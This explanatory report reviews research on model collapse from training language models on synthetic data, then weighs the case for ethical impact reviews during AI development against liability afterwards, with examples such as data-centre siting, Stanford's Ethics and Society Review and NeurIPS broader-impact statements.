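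Statisticians can correct the underestimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance in any single run still tends to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a quantity that rises by half and then falls by half ends up at 75% of its starting value. After 100 corrected rounds with n = 100, the average variance over many runs still equals the original variance, but the median is down to about 36% of it (about 13% without the correction). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run matters more, because nobody can afford to train the same series of large models many times and average the results.

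Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds before the spread disappears grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, the expected variance would take about a million rounds to fall to 37% of its original value.

### Why rare things disappear first

Suppose a word appears once in a collection of a million words. If a program generates a new collection of the same size using the same word frequencies, it has a 37% chance of leaving that word out. If it does, a later program that learns only from the new collection can't learn the word. For a word that appears ten times, the chance of losing it in the first round is about 1 in 22,000.

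A formula from Suresh and colleagues gives the chance that a word survives repeated copying:

| Appearances in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A word's chance of disappearing depends on how many times it appears and hardly at all on the size of the collection. A huge collection could therefore lose many of its rarest words within a few rounds, even though it would take a very long time to collapse completely. An average quality score might barely change, because those words made up so little of the text.

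Real language models can produce phrases that weren't in their training data, so a lost expression may reappear. They also make errors that this calculation leaves out, because a model may be unable to represent the data exactly or training may not find the best settings. The next model then learns from those errors too.

### The first well-known demonstration

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each one, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it generate another, and so on for nine generations.

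In one version of the experiment, the later models were not trained on any of the original articles. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28. In another, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

The output became more predictable overall, but it also included strange passages that the first model would never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits.

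The experiment probably exaggerates how fast ordinary use would degrade a model. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording and so removes variety before the next model is trained. In an earlier version of the study, the models got worse but did not become useless. Their perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*.

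### Keeping the old data

The main reply is that earlier data remains available after a model is trained. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error rose with every round. When they added the output to everything collected so far, the error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the data that kept the error from rising didn't have to be human-written.

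They explained the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, by multiplying each input (floor area, age and so on) by a weight and adding up the results. In their model, there are d inputs and T houses, and the prices include random noise with variance σ². The first model's expected error is:

E = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

The first model then produces artificial prices for the same houses, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had already shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each set of prices replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the sets accumulate, the error after k rounds is:

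E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. They also considered a case in which the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output:

| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | 10 × E | 100 × E | Grows without limit |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 2.9 × E | 5.2 × E | Grows without limit, but slowly |
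| All data so far, including the original | 1.55 × E | 1.63 × E | At most 1.645 × E |

The result depends on keeping old data in the training set. In round k, the newest batch is only 1/k of the total, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/k as much, and the squared shift is 1/k² as large. The middle row shows that a bigger dataset alone isn't enough. But the original data doesn't need to remain a fixed share of the total, and its share falls to 1% by round 100.

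We can learn little about rare cases from the proof, because only the prices are artificial. The houses stay the same in every round, so an unusual house can't disappear. In a separate experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. Developers also can't always train on all their data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error appears to stabilise when each model trains on a sample of the accumulated data, but nobody had proved that it must.

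### Can a small amount do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also used linear regression, but assumed that the synthetic data follows a slightly wrong rule. With n training examples, of which a share p are synthetic, the error is approximately:

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here c² measures how far the synthetic rule departs from the real one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below p²c². If c² is 1, that minimum is 0.01 with 10% synthetic data and 0.0001 with 1%.

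The two results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed that artificial prices contain random noise, which partly averages out as data accumulates, whereas a systematic mistake doesn't. The teams also define collapse differently, Gerstgrasser and colleagues as an error that grows without limit and Dohmatob and colleagues as an error that stops falling. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled and then levelled off, and researchers looking at the same graph disagreed about whether the model had collapsed.

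The argument has continued. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that mixing in a small, fixed proportion of real data isn't enough to stop it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) focuses more on where the synthetic data comes from. In its mathematical model, a system can learn entirely from another system's output without collapsing if that other system learned only from stable sources. Systems collapse when they learn, directly or indirectly, from systems that have no stable source.

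Developers can also try to filter out synthetic text, although *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. Even a mediocre filter could help. Suppose 30% of a collection of English pages is machine-written, and a developer removes every page flagged by the detector that Visokay and colleagues used. At that detector's error rates, the machine-written share would fall to 11%. The floor in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula depends on the square of that share, so it would drop by 87%, as long as the machine-written text the detector misses is no worse than the text it catches.

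### Why developers use synthetic data on purpose

Synthetic data works best when something other than the model can check it. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 maths problems and gets 30% of them right. An automatic checker that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would keep 285 correct answers and 35 wrong ones, so the next model would train on answers that are 89% correct. The checker has added information that the first model didn't have, which never happens in the bell-curve example. A test suite can do the same for code, and a person who picks the better of two replies does it less reliably for conversation.

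Simple rules can detect some kinds of faulty output, but not a dull or subtly false encyclopaedia article. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had open models generate diagrams of sentence structure, then used such rules to repair the many that were invalid.

Another approach is to have a model rewrite human text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster. The comparison used unfiltered web pages, so part of the benefit may come from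 tidying up bad writing.

Textbooks that a model wrote from scratch did worse. Models trained only on these textbooks made notably more errors. A mixture containing 67% textbooks was also worse than plain web text, but a mixture with 33% was better once the models had trained on about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training, so their results can't show what would happen if the improved models wrote the next textbooks.

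*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers about 300 training runs and reports that performance fell by 8–15% once synthetic data exceeded 30% of the training data. The best share in Kang and colleagues' tests was also about 30%, but their mixtures with 67% rewritten pages did about as well as those with 33%, and Microsoft used about 40% synthetic data for Phi-4, so 30% isn't a general limit. How developers make and select synthetic data seems to matter at least as much as the percentage.

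A developer who adds synthetic data deliberately knows which model wrote it, can reject bad examples and can drop the whole batch if it makes a test model worse. Machine-written web pages come without labels, and the people who posted them may not have checked them. But even checked data can lose variety. A checker that accepts every correct proof will accept 10,000 that use the same method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that relying on a few synthetic sources makes models more fragile, and says the standard remedy is to keep including human data.

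### How serious is the threat to leading models?

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that machine-written text on the web is unlikely to make future leading models useless. The biggest developers already have large collections of text from before chatbots, and they keep improving their filters. Their models have also become far more capable while such text has spread, which would be hard to explain if collapse were fast.

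Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, in which a model produces only one output. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because rare expressions can disappear long before then, as the table of word survival shows. The researchers accept that models will lose some rare material but don't know how much.

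Old collections also don't cover recent subjects, such as a law passed last year or a slang term invented last month. Developers need new text for these, and much of it is machine-written. Shumailov and colleagues think this gives an advantage to companies that collected their data early. Common Crawl's public archive reduces that advantage for web pages, but a newcomer can't easily match an established company's records of how people use its chatbot. Small developers who fine-tune a model on a chatbot's unchecked answers are at greater risk, because they may have neither a good filter nor much original data to mix in.

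### Languages with little text online

Jarvis and colleagues argue in their May 2026 position paper that collapse will first reach "low-resource" communities, by which they mean those with little data online, or too little money and computing power to collect data and train models. An idiom that appears ten times in all the available text is much easier to lose than one that appears a million times. Speakers of a small language rarely have a large archive of text from before chatbots, and paying people to write new text is expensive.

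They use Dohmatob and colleagues' regression model to illustrate the extra cost. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much real data, 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. If 10% of the data is synthetic, they say, it takes 100,000. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on an assumption about the quality of the synthetic data. Setting σ²d to 100 in the simplified formula, which reproduces their figures for real data, shows how much:

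| Quality of the synthetic 10% (c²) | Examples needed for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 |
| 1 | No amount is enough |

Dohmatob and colleagues describe synthetic data with a c² of 0.1 as high quality, 0.5 as low and 1 as very low. The figure of 100,000 therefore applies only to very low-quality data, and with high-quality data the extra amount needed would be about a tenth as large. Models tend to write worse in languages they have seen less of, so synthetic text in a small language may well have a higher c² than text in English. Nobody has measured this, and a formula for linear regression can't be used to calculate how many sentences a language model needs.

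Jarvis and colleagues also ran a small test with GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. They measured its perplexity on sentences in several languages, added sentences it had generated and measured again. The languages' scores moved closer together, which they interpret as a loss of diversity. They call the test preliminary, and it is weak evidence. GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English, and the languages that shifted most were Swedish and Polish, which have far more text online than most of the world's languages. The paper also gives the number of added sentences as 5,000 in one place and 2,000 in another.

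Their prediction that small languages will have a higher share of synthetic text is plausible, because a chatbot can write a page in a small language faster than the language's few online authors can. This pattern isn't yet visible in the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues found more machine-written text on English pages than on the average page, but their average includes other widely used languages, so it can't show whether the prediction holds for small ones.

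Filtering is also harder in these languages, because the detector that Visokay and colleagues used misses much more machine-written text outside English. If it wrongly flagged human pages at the same rate as in English, filtering with it would reduce a 30% machine-written share only to 22%, compared with 11% in English. Filters can also remove genuine writing. The filter for one large web dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words, including pages on which minorities had reclaimed those words.

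Jarvis and colleagues concede that speakers of a small language are probably better off with synthetic text in a multilingual dataset than with an even smaller share of it. They also acknowledge that unequal access to money and computing could explain much of the harm without any collapse. They ask governments and universities to build protected collections of text known to be written by people. These would be useful even if collapse turned out to be mild, because models already perform worse in languages for which they have little data.

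## Why review ethical costs during development instead of afterwards?

An ethical impact review is a structured assessment of whom a project may harm and how, done by people with some power to change the project. There is a strong case for doing one during development when decisions will be hard to reverse, such as where to build a data centre or whether to publish a dataset containing people's medical records. The case is weak for decisions that a developer can change quickly, such as how a chatbot words its refusals.

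### The argument step by step

Supporters of early review rely on five premises:

1. People can foresee some of a model's harms while its developers are still making the decisions that cause them.
2. Changing those decisions later costs more, and some of their effects are permanent.
3. A review would find some of the harms, and the developer would act on the findings.
4. The savings would exceed the cost of the review, including any delay.
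5. Lawsuits and fines afterwards would not prevent the same harms equally well.

If all five are true of a decision, the developer should review its ethical costs before making it. They are all true of only some decisions, so the argument doesn't justify reviewing every decision.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Harms tend to be hard to foresee when they are easy to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

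A technology becomes harder to change partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it. Groups with an interest in keeping it then form and obstruct controls, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, so there may be less time than usual before this happens.

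Governments face the same problem when they write rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. One of Collingridge's answers was to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of putting a mistake right. A planner can do this without knowing what will go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one data-centre design costs $90 million to build and $60 million to alter later, while a more flexible design costs $100 million to build and $10 million to alter. If q is the chance of having to alter it, the average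 costs in millions are:

- Cheaper design: 90 + 60q
- Flexible design: 100 + 10q

The flexible design costs less on average if q, the chance that the project will have to change course, is above 20%. To choose between the designs, the planner needs only a rough idea of how often such projects have to change course.

### Review at every decision point

Constructive technology assessment, developed mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark, tries to influence a technology while engineers are still designing it. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip describe a shift from assessing the impacts of new technologies to bringing more people into their design. *Constructive Technology Assessment* counts an activity as constructive assessment only if it aims to influence the design, so a report that arrives after the developer has settled the design does not qualify.

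Responsible innovation is a later and broader version of this idea. In an influential 2013 framework, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it four parts. Anticipation means exploring what might happen without claiming to predict it. Inclusion means listening to the people a project could affect, and reflexivity means that researchers question their own aims and assumptions. Responsiveness means changing the project as a result. One way to put this into practice is a stage gate, where work stops until reviewers agree it may continue.

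Stage gates divide one large, uncertain decision into several smaller ones. A model developer could review its data plan before collecting anything, each labelling supplier before signing a contract, a data centre site before buying the land, and the finished model before release. Reviewers at each gate need to foresee only the effects of the next commitment, and they know more each time. Before release, for example, the developer can test whether the model reproduces text from books verbatim, which nobody could measure before training it.

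By then, though, the developer has already copied the books, so repeated review eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) says the same of its own proposals, which include records of training material that outsiders could inspect while developers can still modify or retrain the model.

### Can anyone foresee the harms?

Critics of early review can point to poor past predictions, such as the 2022 estimate that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even highly sophisticated lists of risks can't reliably include harms that appear only when people use a system. Reviewers of ChatGPT in 2022 would probably not have predicted that the volunteers behind curl would stop paying for reports of security flaws. Completing a checklist can also make developers overconfident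 about harms that aren't on it.

But many of the costs of generative AI are familiar. Before building a cooling tower, engineers can estimate how much water it will evaporate. An employer who hires people to read descriptions of child abuse can expect some of them to suffer. The builders of CommonPool expected their image dataset to contain sensitive data. Collingridge thought that knowing about similar past decisions could be enough to avoid big mistakes, even without detailed knowledge of the new technology.

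The objection does hold against a single early review that claims to cover everything, and against confident forecasts of indirect effects on politics or culture. For those, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating what is uncertain, monitoring the results and revising the controls.

### Does waiting make a fix more expensive?

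Engineers have often taken it on faith that late fixes cost more, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2004 study of NASA projects, Stecklein and colleagues compared the cost of correcting a mistake in a system's requirements, which state what the system has to do, at different stages of a project. If a correction costs 1 unit while engineers are writing the requirements, it costs 21 to 78 units during testing and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. The systems included a military aircraft and a communications satellite.

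For ordinary software, by contrast, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. They examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. They also traced nearly every citation of the supposed rule that late fixes take more effort to one 1981 textbook and related works, with data from as far back as the era of punch cards. All 171 projects used a disciplined development method promoted by the employer of two of the four researchers, so less disciplined teams might get worse results. The study also measured only developers' effort, not the harm that faults did to users before being fixed.

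A developer can change a chatbot's instructions or filters quickly, but a data centre is much harder to change once it is built. A trained model is somewhere in between, because removing what it learned from a particular book may require retraining it.

### Which decisions are hard to reverse

| Cost | Decision that largely fixes it | What the developer can still change | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
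| Electricity and water | Choosing the site and cooling system | Power contracts, and cooling at a high price | Past emissions and water use |
| Harm to data workers | Signing the supplier's contract | Pay, time limits and support | What workers have already seen |
| Use of people's work and data | Collecting the data and training on it | Stored files, later models and filters | Copies that other people have made |
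| Unmarked synthetic content | Releasing a generator without provenance marks | Marks on future output | Unmarked material already in circulation |

The siting of data centres is the clearest case of lock-in. Collingridge identified long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and a big data centre has all of them. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build extra supply in case demand grows, and consumers then use more because the supply is there. Utilities that build for data centres could repeat this pattern if they try to attract more data centres to pay for the new equipment. Kaveh Madani of the UN University calls for planning "before infrastructure and dependencies become locked in", according to *AI is Threatening Natural Resources for Billions, UN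 Scientists Warn*.

Annotation contracts are easier to correct. A client can pay more when a contract is renewed, and an employer can pay overdue wages. Trauma is the exception, so before signing, it is most important to review whether workers will know what material they are going to see and can refuse it without losing their jobs.

Timing also matters in data collection because people can only give permission beforehand. A company can later apologise to a novelist or pay damages, but the novelist can no longer choose whether to allow the collection. Deleting the data doesn't fully reverse it either, as LAION's withdrawal of its image dataset showed.

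A company that runs a generative model on its own servers can add a watermark later with a software update, although earlier output will remain unmarked. If it publishes the model's parameters, it can't update the copies people have downloaded. But publication also allows scrutiny. Cooper and colleagues could measure how much of each book a model had memorised because the models they studied were open. A review should therefore weigh the harm that publication makes permanent against the scrutiny it allows.

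### Evidence that may disappear

A delay can also destroy evidence investigators need. Spector-Bagdady's 2025 paper, which calls for prospective standards for generative AI in research, starts from an inconsistency in American rules. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show an injury, whereas a researcher who skips required steps for protecting participants breaks the rules even if nobody gets hurt. A scientist who publishes false data commits misconduct only if they acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

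From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service deceived Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and kept them from getting treatment so that it could study their syphilis. Congress and regulators responded to the scandal with strict rules that required safeguards before research on people began, instead of relying on injured people to sue. In the early 1980s, however, scientists argued that punishing data fraud afterwards would be enough because colleagues would soon detect it.

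Spector-Bagdady thinks generative models weaken that argument in two ways. Honest researchers may accidentally publish material that a model invented, which the rules excuse, and deliberate fraud becomes harder to prove. Investigators have often relied on physical records, such as the laboratory notebooks they examined in two well-known American cases, one of which ended in exoneration and the other in a penalty. If a model can produce a convincing dataset on request, the clues people use to recognise untrustworthy data may disappear "in potentially irreversible ways".

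The proposed remedy is to penalize scientists for breaking a safeguard, even if no one proves fabrication. For example, if the accepted practice is to disclose that a model generated a figure, a scientist who didn't disclose it would face consequences.

This argument is based on legal history and a few examples, and it doesn't establish that the clues will disappear permanently. Investigators can still ask a hospital whether its patients exist. A disclosure rule can also be hard to enforce, because proving that someone secretly used a model can be nearly as hard as proving fraud. Many journals already require disclosure, but Spector-Bagdady notes that the consequences of not disclosing are unclear.

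The case for keeping records from the start is stronger, because details that take minutes to write down at the time may be impossible to reconstruct years later. Gibson and colleagues, for example, could not establish how the stroke data on Kaggle was collected. If the person who first compiled it had written a few verifiable lines naming the hospital and the dates, they could have checked.

### A simple cost test

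Early review saves money overall if:

Cost of review < chance of the harm × chance that review finds it × saving from fixing it early

Take an invented data centre whose cooling might overload a town's water system:

- Cost of the review: $200,000
- Chance that the planned cooling would overload the system: 20%
- Chance that the review notices: 50%
- Saving: $21 million to replace the cooling later − $1 million to redesign it now = $20 million

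The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million = $2 million, ten times the cost of the review. Small changes to the story can reverse the result:

| Invented case | Expected saving | Cost of review | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, as above | $2 million | $200,000 | Yes |
| The developer acts on only one finding in 20 | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| The review also delays opening, at a cost of $5 million | $2 million | $5.2 million | No |
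| A chatbot's wording, where an early fix saves $100,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | No |

The second row matters because organisations often ignore good advice. NASA's *D&NF Life Cycle Cost Study Report* found that the agency's own reviews had identified many of the problems behind its cost overruns, but that project teams had not followed through. The test should therefore also factor in the chance that someone acts on a finding. False alarms also add to the cost. If the review wrongly flagged 30% of harmless designs and each unnecessary redesign cost $1 million, that would add 0.8 × 0.3 × $1 million = $240,000, and the original review would still save more than it cost.

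Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on whose savings are counted. Suppose the developer would bear only $1 million of the $20 million and the town's households would bear the rest. The developer's own expected saving is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000, half the cost of the review. A company that counts only its own savings would skip the review, even though the expected saving for everyone combined is $2 million. Voluntary review is therefore least likely for externalities, the costs that fall on outsiders, although that is where outsiders most need it.

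If nobody can repair the damage later, early review saves the value of the harm avoided, minus the cost of the early change. That makes review more worthwhile for permanent harms, but it requires putting a price on harms such as trauma. This comparison also can't settle whether a developer may use someone's work or personal data without asking, because it would allow this whenever other people gained enough. Even where money is a good measure, the figures are usually guesses.

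### Delay and the advantage of large firms

Delaying a useful model by a month withholds its benefits for that month, and the people it would have helped rarely know what they missed. Reviewers have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for harm they allow but not for benefits they delay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of companies that buy access to AI, finds that audits and fines increase spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, and so may slow adoption.

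Review also costs small developers proportionately more. The hypothetical $200,000 review would add 0.02% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 20% to the cost of a $1 million one. Requiring a review for every model could therefore give the largest companies an advantage, even though the rule is meant to restrain them.

Running the review alongside development avoids much of the delay. Reviewers can study a site while engineers are still drawing up plans, and work needs to stop only if a serious problem remains unresolved. A regulator can also reserve full reviews for decisions that are hard to reverse. Exempting small organisations altogether would be a mistake, because LAION was a non-profit and its dataset still spread abuse images. Shared tools, such as software that checks a dataset against known abuse images, would help small developers more than an exemption.

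These replies don't fully answer the objection. Advance review is a poor use of money for minor features that developers can easily correct, and even a well-designed scheme will delay some good projects. The rules can also take effect too late. EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Some of those systems may be firmly established by then.

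### Reviews for show

A developer can choose friendly reviewers, ask them narrow questions and publish only the favourable findings. Such a review may be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise have objected. Genus and Stirling warn that even in sincere responsible innovation, participants may discuss only how to carry out a plan that powerful organisations have already chosen, and never whether to choose a different one. For example, a committee could spend months improving a video generator's labels without asking whether the generator is useful enough to justify the electricity it uses.

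Supporters can reply that this is a reason to give reviewers real power. Collingridge favoured trial and error in which different interest groups share power and each has a veto. Giving everyone a veto would probably stop many worthwhile projects, but weaker powers could still be effective. Reviewers could publish their findings without the developer's approval, and the developer could be required to respond before signing a contract or starting to build.

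These powers don't fully answer the objection, because the companies that most need an independent review have the most reason to resist one. The argument for early review also can't establish how often real schemes change a project, because that is a factual question.

### Would liability work better?

Economists have a well-developed case for letting companies act and making them pay for any harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can spend $1 million on precautions that reduce the chance of a $50 million harm from 10% to 4%. The precautions lower the expected harm from $5 million to $2 million. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will therefore buy them without a regulator telling it to. In general, it will try to minimise:

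Spending on precautions + chance of harm × size of harm

This is also the total cost to society, so the company's interest and the public's coincide.

According to *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), liability also has the advantages of using what victims know about how they were harmed and of incurring administrative costs only when harm occurs, whereas reviewers have to examine harmless projects too. Liability can even encourage care before any harm occurs, because an insurer that can see how careful a company is can charge careless companies more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if insurers prove very good at reducing certain harms, that is a reason to make AI developers more liable for them.

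The incentive weakens when victims don't sue. If only one harm in ten leads to payment, the precautions in the example save the company an expected $300,000, so it won't spend $1 million on them. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by ten, but the company might not have the $500 million it would then owe.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

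- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether anyone would sue
- how much each system costs to run

Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, and the largest can afford huge damages. Both facts favour liability, which lets victims sue after harm occurs. But someone whose résumé is in a training set may never find out, and nobody can trace a flood to one data centre's emissions. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) compares AI's harms to public-health problems, which are often hard to detect or measure. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

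Liability should therefore work fairly well when a known person can prove a substantial loss, as authors could in the Anthropic settlement. It works badly when the harm is spread across many people or the company has no money. It is also slow. Residents of Southaven were still waiting for a final judgment on xAI's gas turbines more than a year after the alleged violations began.

European law leaves further gaps. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that make a company liable, even if it isn't at fault, when an AI agent it sells under its own brand harms people. The rules don't cover money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with one of the politicians calling for new rules. But lawmakers are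 split over bringing back the liability rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

Early review can be combined with liability for harm afterwards. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both is generally better than using either alone when regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and companies take too little care because they may escape paying. For generative models, early review would also make liability more effective, because an author or a data worker has a much better chance in court if the developer had to record what it collected, what it told its workers and which warnings it received.

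## What kinds of review exist, and do they change anything?

Some reviews do change projects, mainly when reviewers step in early and control something the developer needs, such as a grant or a building permit. The evidence is thin, because none of the studies described here compared reviewed projects with similar ones that had no review. The schemes also cover very different things:

| Scheme | Who reviews | When | What it covers | Reviewer's power |
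|---|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | A committee | Before a study of people starts | Risks to participants | Can refuse |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | A panel of academics | Before a grant is paid | Risks to society | Can hold up the grant |
| AI conferences' ethics checks | Peer reviewers | After the research | Ethical problems in a paper | Can count against publication |
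| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department using the system | Before launch | Automated government decisions | Sets the safeguards required |
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | The organisation using the system | Before first use | People affected by that use | Must notify a regulator |
| EU energy documentation | The developer | Throughout a model's life | Energy, mainly for training | Regulator can request it and impose fines |
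| UNESCO and ISO guides | The organisation itself | From design onwards | A wide range of harms | None |
| Data-centre permit | Local government | Before construction | Land, water, noise and so on | Can refuse |
| AI company's pre-release tests | The company and testers it invites | Before release | Mainly dangerous capabilities | The company decides |

### Why ordinary ethics boards miss these harms

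University ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, protect people who take part in research. A board can stop a study that would deceive volunteers or expose their medical records. It usually has no authority over a project that studies an algorithm instead of people, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*. Under American guidance, boards should also not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

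A board would therefore normally review a survey of 200 chatbot users, but not a project to train a chatbot on billions of public web pages. Waivers for synthetic data exempt still more research from review. There is a reasonable case for limiting what boards consider, because their members have no special ability to predict a technology's effects on society, and a board that could veto research over such effects could block it simply because it was unpopular. Under this limit, someone other than the board has to examine harm to society.

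### Stanford's grant condition

Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) at Stanford University to fill this gap. Researchers who applied for grants from a Stanford AI institute had to write at least a page about their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. The institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund, then at least two academics from the ESR panel read each one. The institute paid the grant only after this review. The panel could recommend against a project, but the institute made the final decision.

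In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response from all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. Some of the resulting commitments were specific. When the panel asked whether an AI tutor would replace teachers, the research team promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Other commitments were weaker. A team developing stress sensors for workplaces promised to explain the privacy features in its papers, which wouldn't stop an employer from building a version without them.

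Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of the respondents, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design. If it influenced none of the 12 projects without a reply, the share across all 35 would be about 38%.

The figure was lower in interviews with 16 researchers, only four of whom could name a concrete change. Two of those changes were significant. One engineer was reconsidering the project's main research question to put privacy first. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later, while five reported no change. The remaining researcher said the review might have changed the project, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

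The study has no baseline, so it can't show what the researchers would have done without the review. The researchers described their own behaviour to colleagues at the same university, and a few had applied for the grant partly because it came with an ethics review. Every respondent was willing to go through the process again, which shows that it was tolerable.

The panel also paid little attention to the costs of building models. It raised new risks for 26 of the 35 small projects, most often harm to minority groups, misuse and a failure to involve the people affected. The team sorted the concerns into 14 themes, none of which was specifically about energy, water or data workers. Two of the panel's responses were about the use of public data without the knowledge of the people who produced it.

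### Ethics checks at AI conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact on society. Authors had little official guidance on what to write, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected 4 and accepted 7 with conditions. The organisers therefore had power over publication but used it on very few papers. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist.

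*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analysed all 1,898 statements from the 2020 conference, and an earlier study examined 300 of them closely. The statements covered privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects. Both studies describe what researchers wrote after doing their work, so they can't show whether writing a statement changed that work.

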